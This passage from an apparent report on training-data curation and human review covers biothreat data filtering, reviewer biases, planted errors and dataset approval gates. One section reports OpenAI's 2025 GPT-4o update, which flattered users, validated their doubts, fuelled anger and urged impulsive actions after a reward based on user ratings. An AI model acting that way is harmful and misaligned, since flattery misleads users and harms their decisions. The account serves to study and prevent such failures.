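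Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of strong and weak judges, so mixing the two adds more independent evidence. But if one judge errs on 8% of items and the other on 34%, as the weaker models roughly did, they will disagree on about 35% of items and still both be wrong on 3.6%. If people review every disagreement, they would read five times as much as with two strong judges to remove about a quarter of the shared mistakes.

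### Filtering text about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) routed hundreds of millions of documents by topic to build a language model that knows little about biological weapons. Most of the team came from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They focused on models whose weights anyone can download, because users can undo such a model's safety training but cannot easily teach it what it never learned. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related biology.

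The researchers started with scientific papers that the benchmark's makers had sorted into those close to the threat and those about general biology. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers in the first group, and further pruning left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A program searched the 410 million documents in the main training set for these terms. It kept every document with fewer than two of them, or 91.58% of the set, without further review by a person or model.

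The other 8.42%, about 34.5 million documents, could go to a second stage. A person reading one a minute would need nearly 290 working years, so the second stage used a small classifier instead of a human reviewer. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents. About 74,000 carried the labels of their original collections, which rest on expert work. Language models had rewritten about 64,000 as lectures, exams or articles, and had labelled about 60,000 web pages. Expert work therefore influenced the selection of millions of documents that the experts never read. That work was expensive, since the benchmark's makers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, which also cover other subjects.

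The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a second stage with more scientific text. A "blocklist" filter discarded every document containing two or more listed terms, while a "two-step" filter let a classifier keep some of those documents. In the second stage, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents and the two-step filter removed 4.96%, so the classifier kept nearly half of the documents it judged.

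| Filter in main stage | Filter in shorter stage | Threat questions, options shown | Threat questions, options not shown | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Two-step | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-step | Two-step | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

All the filters sharply reduced what the model knew about the topic, and none clearly harmed its performance elsewhere. The small differences among the three filtered models could be due to chance, which favours the classifier because it returned millions of documents to the training set without obvious harm. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat text, over ten times as many as existing safeguards had. They could still use the knowledge when a prompt supplied it, so filtering would not stop a model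 that can search the web from using what it finds.

### What the blocklist could not show

In the researchers' tests, the blocklist had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on documents from the benchmark collections and 44% when the test also included web pages. Some of the listed terms, such as "microcephaly" and "memory b cells", often appear in ordinary medical writing. The researchers accepted low precision because the second stage could correct it and they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Precision was probably lower still on the real training set. More than a third of the test documents were about the threat, whereas a version of the classifier with a much higher cut-off removed only 0.94% of the main training set. If that is near the true share, about one in nine escalated documents was actually about the threat.

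The recall figure is more doubtful. All of the roughly 75,000 web pages that supplied training and test examples came from pages the blocklist had escalated, so it could not have missed any of them. Its recall was therefore measured on scientific papers, rewritten versions of those papers and web pages it had already caught, but not on the web pages it had passed, which made up more than nine-tenths of the training data.

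A blocklist cannot catch a document that explains a dangerous method in everyday words, uses a nickname for an organism or contains just one listed term. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that the classifier might also fail on lectures, news reports or exam questions if it learned mostly from papers, so they added the rewritten documents. But the classifier only receives documents that the blocklist escalates, so it can't remove a plainly worded lecture that the blocklist misses.

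Tests of the finished models give some indirect evidence about the unread 91.58% of the data. The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to answer without seeing the options, so the unread data cannot have taught them much about the benchmark's questions. This is reassuring for models of this size, but a larger model might learn from fewer examples, and the benchmark may not cover what the blocklist missed.

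Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, address a different weakness of document filters, which must either discard a useful page because of one unwanted paragraph or keep the paragraph. Their classifier marks individual tokens. The training program then either ignores the marked tokens when it adjusts the model or also hides them from the model. Using medicine as a harmless test topic, they trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared them with unfiltered models. An unfiltered model matched the largest token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Token filtering also did less harm to knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

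Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work well if they lowered its threshold, accepting more false alarms to miss less, and trained with enough computing power. This reduces the need for perfect labels but makes the filter harder to check. A reviewer can't judge a rejected word alone, so she needs to see the surrounding passage with the removed words marked. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on a real dangerous topic or in much larger models.

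### Labelling as part of the job

People can also label items that come up in their ordinary work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes such a system at Airbnb, where the "agents" are human customer-support staff. When a customer writes in, a language model drafts two replies. Staff mark which is better, record whether they used it and why, rate the documents the model relied on, and name any it should have found. Forty people did this for more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 a day each, and the paper reports that they remained about as productive as colleagues who did no labelling.

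Airbnb's order of work is the reverse of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where software chose documents and other software judged them using examples that people had labelled earlier. At Airbnb, people judge first, and an LLM then removes labels that fit poorly with the instructions or with what the staff member told the customer. This screening removed 14.3% of examples before the company trained the search part of the system and 34.5% before it trained the part that writes replies. People also check a sample of the labels.

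Screening raised the search system's recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 75 results, from 67.0% to 70.8%, and citations also became more accurate. The helpfulness and correctness of replies did not change significantly, even though the judge had discarded a third of the examples for that task. So the judge removed some noise, but much of what it removed from the reply data may have been harmless.

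Labels made during live work were also more consistent than those from the company's older process, in which staff labelled past cases in spreadsheets and a separate tool. Agreement on whether a document was relevant rose from 0.44 to 0.92. This score averages the opinions of human experts and a language model, so it partly measures whether staff agree with the model. Staff who named missing documents during the conversation agreed with the verifiers 76.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% for staff who did so afterwards. For the other tasks, the delay made little difference.

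Zhao and colleagues do not let the model propose missing documents, because that takes practical knowledge of the job. A good label based on the same knowledge could look wrong to the judge. If a policy changed yesterday and a staff member follows the new one, her label may contradict the instructions given to the judge. The sample that people check should therefore include labels the judge removed as well as those it kept.

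### Reading a share of what the software keeps

Every signal in this section can miss items without anyone noticing, so a team has to read a random sample of the items it did not send to a person, just as it reads unflagged items to estimate a filter's recall. The team must choose this sample without regard to confidence, topic or disagreement, or the sample will have the same gaps as the signals.

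Suppose two judges label the imaginary team's million pages and disagree on about 65,000, which go to reviewers. The data lead also has people read a random 2,000 of the other 935,000 pages, which takes about 33 hours and costs $1,000. Two judges that each err independently on about 3.4% of pages would disagree that often, and the readers would then find two or three mistakes. Judges like the correlated ones in the table could also disagree that often, but the readers would then find about 100. The 3.5% threshold corresponds to 70 mistakes in the sample, which is far enough from both results for her to tell the cases apart.

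If the readers find 100 mistakes, reviewing all 935,000 pages would be worthwhile under the rule but would cost $467,500. She will probably look for a cheaper way first, and she can check what the mistakes have in common to find one. If 60 of them are pages in Scots, she can send every Scots page to a reviewer who reads the language and draw a new random sample from the remaining pages.

Random items also make better training examples for the next filter. If reviewers see only items that the old filter scored with low confidence, and the team retrains only on reviewed items, the new filter gets no examples of the old one's confident mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues could have reduced this problem by having Llama, the model that labelled their web pages, also label a random sample of pages that the blocklist had passed. Experts could then have checked the pages that Llama flagged, plus a few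 that it did not, in case it had missed some too.

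## Why reviewers miss errors

The routing calculation assumed that a reviewer gets 1% of items wrong, which is optimistic for bad items, the ones that matter most. In experiments, people looking for errors have missed between a fifth and two-thirds of them. They miss errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Accepting the machine's suggestion

To save time, developers often have a model label each item and ask a person to confirm or correct the label. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

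In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people this kind of work. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. People caught 82% of errors with a misspelt number, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's rules about what counts, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

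Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, both wrong and correct, so more errors got through but overall accuracy barely changed. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference. Participants who had said in an earlier survey that they liked AI and automation let more errors through than sceptics did.

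Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have made without them, and the 31% may mostly reflect difficult rules. The typing result is easier to apply. If rejecting a label takes more work than accepting it, reviewers will accept more bad labels. A team could require the same work for both, for example by having reviewers mark the passage that supports their decision.

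### Seeing an answer first

A suggestion can also influence reviewers who don't particularly trust machines. *Anchoring* is the tendency of people's judgement to shift toward the first answer they see, especially if that answer is plausible.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied 410 annotators, some of whom worked alone while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4. The main material was 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, which annotators tagged with any of 20 themes. Five people read each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

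The annotators' majority choice matched 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when they worked without seeing them, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. The effect was about as strong when the screen did not label the suggestions as coming from an AI, so trust in AI cannot be the whole explanation. The share of suggestions that all five annotators accepted also rose from 8% to 38% when the suggested themes were pre-highlighted. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster.

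The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Annotators working alone found 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found 19. Some of the extra 15 may be real cases that the first group missed, since the themes are open to interpretation and the annotators were not experts. But labels made this way cannot be used to test the model. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels people made after seeing its answers.

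Anchoring would also bias estimates that use a human sample to correct a judge's total. In the earlier example, people's corrections raised the estimate from 3.0% to 3.4%. If they had seen the judge's labels and accepted half of its mistakes of each kind, the estimate would have been 3.2%. The range around it would also have been narrower, because the people and the judge would have appeared to agree more often.

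### When a reviewer makes the result worse

People who review a model's decisions can do worse than the model would have done alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

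When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

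Nearly all of those systems predate generative AI. The same three researchers have since published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up that covers only generative AI. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, humans and AI together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. This supports the earlier finding but is not an independent test of it. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding and reading the studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

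Results were better when people and AI did separate parts of a task, which fits the case for routing, although the researchers call this finding exploratory. If an automated judge is more accurate than the available reviewers, asking them to approve each of its labels may well make the dataset worse. The same reviewers can still help measure the judge's accuracy by labeling a random sample without seeing its answers, as long as their mistakes differ from the judge's.

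### When there is little to find

People miss a larger share of bad items when bad items are rare. Researchers have mostly studied this *low-prevalence effect* in visual searches, such as reading mammograms or checking luggage X-rays. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of their targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

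Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When one picture in ten was cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. This is what one would expect when each person is more likely to miss an item than to catch it. If each reviewer catches a bad item with probability $q$, a majority of three catches it with probability

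$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q),$$

which is less than $q$ whenever $q$ is below one half. For $q = 0.4$, it is 0.35. If the team instead acts whenever any one of the three flags an item, it catches 78%, provided the reviewers' misses are independent, though it will also get more false alarms.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop looking sooner, or demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Telling people to slow down does little to help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review failed remedies, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked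 at.

These experiments used pictures, and the effect may be larger or smaller for text. If it carries over, it would make filters look better than they are. The earlier filter for abusive text had an estimated recall of 89%. If the people who read its unflagged items caught only 60% of the bad ones, its true recall was about 83%. When bad items are common, people instead raise more false alarms. Four in five flagged items were judged bad, so the readers may also have marked some harmless ones as bad, which would overstate the filter's precision. The team can avoid much of this by mixing flagged and unflagged items in one queue and hiding which is which, much as the Slovak speaker labelled web pages without knowing which rule had picked them.

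### More output than reviewers

The best recent evidence on overload comes from software development, where programmers review each other's code before it goes into the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. The developers submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

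By April 2026 the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

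Quality did not visibly suffer, as developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, although He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many kinds of defect. The data also come from only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes similar pressure across organisations and warns that it can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. It also cites a company, StrongDM, that forbids human review of its agents' code.

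Data review differs from code review in two ways. Bad code often breaks something, so somebody notices and reverses the change, but a bad training example causes no error message. Code reviewers also have more work as the amount of code grows, whereas data reviewers can audit a sample that need not grow with the pool, so they need not read twice as fast when a curation agent doubles its output. More reviewers are needed if the agent produces more separate datasets or recipes, because each dataset or recipe needs its own check.

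### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Sometimes a reviewer seems to miss an error because she does not think it is one. The annotators in the New York study agreed only weakly to moderately when they worked alone, and the two people who read the same Czech documents for HPLT reported very different amounts of unnatural text. A developer who treats every disagreement with the majority as a mistake will lose these differences and may misjudge a careful reviewer as a bad one.

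Other disagreements come from mistakes. Experts had settled the correct answers to the emissions task in advance, but only 21% of people correctly accepted one company's figure, because they had to understand the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. A clearer instruction or a trained reviewer could fix that, but couldn't settle a dispute over whether a sentence demeans someone. To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, a team has to keep each person's label and a short reason for it, not just the majority's answer.

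Model suggestions hide both kinds of disagreement. Teams often measure label quality by how often annotators agree, but five people who have all seen the same suggestion will agree more often whether or not it is right.

### Annotators who use language models

Even if the team hides its model's answers, an annotator can paste the item into a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West were the first to measure how often this happens, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise research abstracts. Using keystrokes and a text classifier, they estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model.

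In July 2023 the same team and others repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) put the rate of model use there at about a third. In a second experiment with 720 workers, asking people directly not to use a model and showing the text as a picture so that nobody could copy it cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 workers who left unmistakable signs of using a model, only 11 admitted it. The model-written summaries were much more alike than the human ones but kept more of the important keywords, so a manager who checked only quality might have preferred them.

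In the newest measurement, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones with 250 people in July and August 2025. They suspected under 10% of respondents on Prolific of using a model for a written answer, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, asking people not to use AI brought the number detected to zero. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of the answers. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers had no certain way to tell who had used a model. Because the tasks were different, it is also unclear from these figures whether use has risen since 2023. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for written text said they had noticed model-written answers. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, so some of the others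 had probably missed them.

All these measurements involve writing tasks. None of the studies measured how often annotators ask a model which of two boxes to tick, and a click leaves much less evidence than a pasted paragraph.

A human check is useful because people make different mistakes from the model. Suppose an LLM judge is wrong on 8% of items, and a team pays people to label a random sample to measure this. If a third of the labels come from a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the judge, the team will measure an error rate of about 5.3%, even if all the other labels are correct. If 80% of the labels do, it will measure 1.6%. A chatbot from another company would share only some of the judge's mistakes, so the distortion would be smaller. But the team would not know that people had used a chatbot, let alone which one, and would record all the labels as human. In these studies,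 the choice of platform made more difference than any rule did, which is a good reason to use known and fairly paid reviewers for the small samples that matter most.

### What abusive material does to reviewers

Some of this work harms the people who do it. In January 2023 Time magazine interviewed four workers in Kenya who had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could build a filter for toxic text. All four said the work had scarred them mentally. Their employer offered counselling, which they described as rare and unhelpful, partly because of pressure to be productive. Four interviews are too few to show how common such harm is.

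In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators who said their work caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The company also promised access to counsellors, and tools that mute sound and show videos in black and white by default. The settlement did not establish what caused the illnesses, and it is not evidence that the tools prevent them.

Matching against known files protects people more directly, because nobody has to look at those files again. For new material, a team can limit how many people see it and how often, and can warn them beforehand. People reviewing a random sample of raw web data get no such warning.

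### Remedies

The remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own label before they see the machine's. Schroeder and colleagues did not test this order, but their unaided group shows the independent judgment that the first label would preserve. Reviewers can revise their label after seeing the machine's, and the team keeps both versions so it can see whether they often change correct labels to wrong ones.

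A second reviewer helps if she works without seeing the first one's answers. Two separate reviews also make it possible to estimate how many errors both people missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 21 errors, another finds 20, and 14 are the same. The second reviewer caught 14 of the first one's 21, or two-thirds, so if her 20 are also two-thirds of the total, there were about 30 errors. Together they found 27, so about three remain. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everybody. That seems to be common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites work in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

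The evidence for limiting reviewers' hours and volume is weaker. The findings on drifting attention and silent approvals make limits sensible, but none of these experiments shows how many hours or items are too many. A team can find its own limit by planting errors and tracking how well reviewers catch them over a shift.

### Planting known errors

Airports already test screeners by using software to project a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score drops too low go back for training.

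Planted items can also improve the search itself. Becker and colleagues had students look for a T among Ls, with a T in one picture out of ten. When the researchers scattered 50 extra pictures with a T among 250 real pictures, and pointed out the T after each answer, the students found more of the real Ts, with hardly any more false alarms. In a second experiment with two targets, the benefit was greater for the letter the researchers planted more often, so planting private addresses would probably do little to help reviewers notice hate speech.

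Chen and Howe found less benefit with simulated mammograms. They compared two independent readers with a single reader who had the same total workload because many planted targets were added. In their more realistic test, the single reader found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and was not convincingly better at telling targets from non-targets. This may still suit a team that would rather discard some harmless pages than train on a private one.

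Epping and colleagues planted pictures with known answers in a medical labelling app and used them to correct people's judgments. A third of the pictures people saw had known answers, and a fifth of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. When groups of nine gave yes-or-no answers, they missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and an image classifier trained on their labels missed 24%. In another group, people estimated the probability of cancer, and the researchers used the known pictures to correct first each person's estimates and then the group's average. Misses fell to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. A data audit team could do the same if reviewers gave a probability for each item and the planted items were varied enough.

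Planted errors can also show how many real ones remain. Suppose the imaginary team hides 100 errors in a batch of data, and its reviewers catch 70 of them and also find 21 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same rate,

$$\text{real errors present} \approx \frac{21}{70/100} = 30,$$

so about nine real errors are still in the batch. With numbers this small, chance alone leaves a range of about 22 to 38.

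The calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. This assumption is easy to violate because the quickest errors to plant are mechanical ones, such as swapped digits, which people notice most. The table applies the catch rates from the emissions experiment to the same 21 real errors.

| Kind of error | Share that reviewers catch | Estimated real errors | Still in the data |
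|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt number | 82% | 26 | 5 |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | 77% | 27 | 6 |
| Broken rule | 31% | 68 | 47 |

If the team plants swapped digits but its real errors are broken rules, it will believe that five errors remain when there are about 47. It is safer to plant copies of real errors from earlier audits and calculate a separate detection rate for each kind. Even these are likely to be too easy to catch, since somebody has already noticed each of the originals.

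The team needs a list of the examples it planted so that it can remove them all before training. It should avoid planting abusive material just to keep reviewers alert, because they would have to read more of it. When reviewers are screening for abuse, the team can plant examples that break the same rule in milder words and accept a less certain estimate of how much the reviewers miss.

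## Who can stop a dataset, and on what record

When a reviewer finds a real fault, nothing changes unless somebody acts on it. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers thought that an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, behaved oddly. The company released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and more fully, on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when the company tested them separately, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

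People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear.

Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experienced staff try the model by hand, and gives it to a small number of users to compare with the old version. For this update, the automated results generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold the update back on these impressions alone, and launched it because of the users' response.

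The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

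OpenAI then promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Problems such as deception, hallucination or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, offer volunteers an optional early trial before some of them, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The earlier account had promised a choice of default personalities. ChatGPT later offered several, including Nerdy, whose reward produced the goblins.

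Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the human testers. The case mostly supports the view that a human check without authority changes nothing, since the testers could report a doubt but could not stop the launch. But authority might not have been enough, because testers with a veto could easily have let through a model that felt only "slightly off". The people who made the final decision knew about the testers' doubts but had no rule for how much a vague doubt should count against a good score. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative evidence block a launch provides one.

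All the checks OpenAI describes also came after training. Neither account mentions anyone reading a sample of the highly rated answers before OpenAI used the ratings as a reward. Someone reading them might well have noticed how many flattered the user.

### What a gate needs

An approval gate requires someone to decide whether a dataset can be used before training begins. Few developers publish how they approve training data, so the design below is inferred mostly from known failures.

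The gate should require a new approval whenever something that shapes the data changes, including the sources, the filters, the models that write or judge synthetic data, and the reward. User ratings count as a reward, even if they arrive from the product team as ordinary statistics. In case people forget to ask, software can compute a fingerprint from the source list, the recipe code and the versions of all the models. If the fingerprint does not match an approved one, the training program does not open the dataset.

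Data can also change while the rules stay the same. A new crawl processed with an approved recipe should need a new decision if the share kept from any source or language changes by more than an agreed amount, say a fifth. Someone should also review the combined dataset once before a large training run, because OpenAI's changes each looked fine alone.

One named person, with a named deputy, decides whether to stop a dataset. She should not have proposed the change under review, and her pay should not depend on the release date. A lawyer can advise her on a new source, and a native speaker can advise her on a dialect. She may overrule an adviser but has to write down why, so that even a vague doubt gets an answer.

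The approver needs to see:

- what changed and the reason for it
- the counts before and after, for each source and language
- a random sample of the items that the change adds or removes
- test results, with the amount by which they vary by chance
- any objections, in the objectors' own words

She should read the sample before the proposer's recommendation, because a recommendation would anchor her judgement.

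If nobody answers a request to add data, the new data stays out and training continues on the last approved version. After two working days, the request goes to the approver's deputy. If silence counted as approval, data would get through whenever an approver was on holiday. Removals of suspected abuse material or of somebody's medical records, however, should take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards, because a team can restore a page far more easily than it can remove one from a trained model.

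The team must also be able to undo an approval. OpenAI could reverse its update in about a day because it still had the previous model. If a team finds a fault in a dataset before training, it only has to point the training program back to the previous dataset. After training, the fault is in the model's parameters, so the team has to bring back an older model or train again. It therefore needs to know which models learned from which dataset, and which later datasets contain those models' answers. A team that publishes a dataset loses most of this control because it cannot recall the copies.

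### A change to one threshold

Suppose the imaginary team's quality filter, which almost halved the share of Scots, keeps every page that scores at least 0.5. An engineer wants to raise the threshold to 0.6 because a small model trained on the stricter selection scored 0.4 points higher. The new threshold changes the dataset's fingerprint, so the training program locks the new dataset and the data lead receives a request. All the numbers are invented.

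| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream English pages kept | 760,000 | 688,000 |
| Scots pages kept | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Scots share of the dataset | 2.6% | 1.7% |

The higher score is weak evidence, because the scores of random selections vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The data lead looks instead at the 80,000 pages that the new threshold would remove. She reads 100 of the 72,000 in mainstream English and judges 70 worth keeping. A Scots speaker reads 100 of the 8,000 in Scots and would keep 90.

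The stricter filter would remove about 22,000 bad pages and 58,000 good ones. This may be worthwhile for mainstream English. An earlier audit found that about 4% of the kept pages were bad, and the change would cut this to about 1.3% while removing 7% of the good mainstream pages. In Scots, it would remove 38% of the good pages to get rid of about 800 bad ones. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty, but even if only 82% of the removed Scots pages were good, the filter would still remove more than a third of the good Scots text.

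She refuses the request and writes that she would accept 0.6 for mainstream English if the threshold for Scots stayed at 0.5. The engineer rewrites the rule, and the new version produces 708,000 pages, 2.8% of them in Scots. The changed recipe has a new fingerprint, so it needs its own approval, which she signs within minutes because only one rule has changed.

The readers spent just over three hours on the 200 pages, and the whole decision took perhaps five hours. If the next audit shows that the language detector has been labelling many Scots pages as mainstream English, she can withdraw her approval and the team will return to the earlier dataset.

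### The record behind the decision

The data lead could make this decision only because the pipeline had kept its counts and some of the data it rejected, but the record needed for such a decision is short.

| Entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Dataset version, with a fingerprint of its files | Confirm that the data in training is the data that somebody approved |
| Source list, with licence, collection dates and approval for each source | Find and remove everything from one source |
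| Recipe code, with thresholds, random seeds and model versions | Rebuild the dataset, or trace a fault to the model that wrote or judged the data |
| Counts removed by each step, by source and language | See which step lost a forum or a dialect |
| Random samples of kept and rejected items from each step | Judge whether the step made good decisions |
| Approver's name, date, decision and reasons, with any objections | Ask the right person, and notice a refused request that comes back unchanged |

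Software should write every entry except the last while the pipeline runs, because people who reconstruct counts months later will get some of them wrong. The samples take little space. At ClimbMix's average document length, 1,000 kept and 1,000 rejected documents from each of ten steps total about 14 million tokens, or roughly 60 megabytes of text.

Samples of rejected items can include the material that the filter is meant to remove, so the team should restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed period. The record for the step that matches files against known abuse images should hold only counts.

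### How complete documentation is in practice

Developers who share a dataset can describe it in a *datasheet* by answering a standard set of questions that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. The developers explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. A datasheet summarises the internal record for people who did not build the dataset.

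Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, turned these questions into a checklist and applied it to the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four websites, including Hugging Face and Kaggle. Very few datasets had more than half of the information on the checklist. The study first appeared in 2023, so it describes practice from some years ago.

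Most of the gaps were in information a data reviewer needs. Of the pages, 95% described tasks people had already used the data for, but only 39% described how its makers had sampled, cleaned or labelled it. When the data was collected appeared on 19% of pages, and 2% listed uses to avoid. None explained what happens to older versions.

The newest measurement, *CroissantMiner* (2026), checked 602 research papers that introduce datasets against the 30 fields of Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. The papers documented an average of 19.2 fields, or 64%. Over 99% gave a name, a description and a creator, and over 90% discussed use cases and limitations. Fewer than a quarter reported when the data was collected or what data was missing.

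The higher average may not mean that documentation has improved, because a paper has more room than a download page and the two checklists differ. But both studies found that creators rarely report the collection period. This omission matters because many website owners began to refuse AI crawlers in 2023 and pages from before a certain date are a source of human writing.

Rondina and colleagues also found that every dataset they checked on OpenML and the UC Irvine repository stated its licence, but only 48% of those on Hugging Face did. They attribute such differences largely to whether a site's standard form asks for the information. A gate can likewise prompt people to supply information by rejecting any request with an empty field. The records will then be complete but may still be inaccurate, which is one reason to have software fill in the counts.

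### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest data rules for *high-risk* systems, which are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and certain AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The current text of Article 10 requires their developers to manage training data in a way that suits the system's purpose. Developers have to address where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, which biases could harm people and what is missing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The European Commission's non-binding summary of the article omits that qualifier about the extent possible.

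Article 10 requires an "examination" for biases but does not specify that a person must carry it out, so going by the wording alone, a developer could use software. It would be hard to tell whether a bias matters to the people concerned without somebody looking at some of the data, but the article lets the developer decide whether anyone does.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight of the finished system while it is in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. A data lead needs almost exactly these powers, but Article 14 does not extend them to training data.

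The EU AI Act also requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Where relevant, this must include datasheets covering the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the training data (Annex IV).

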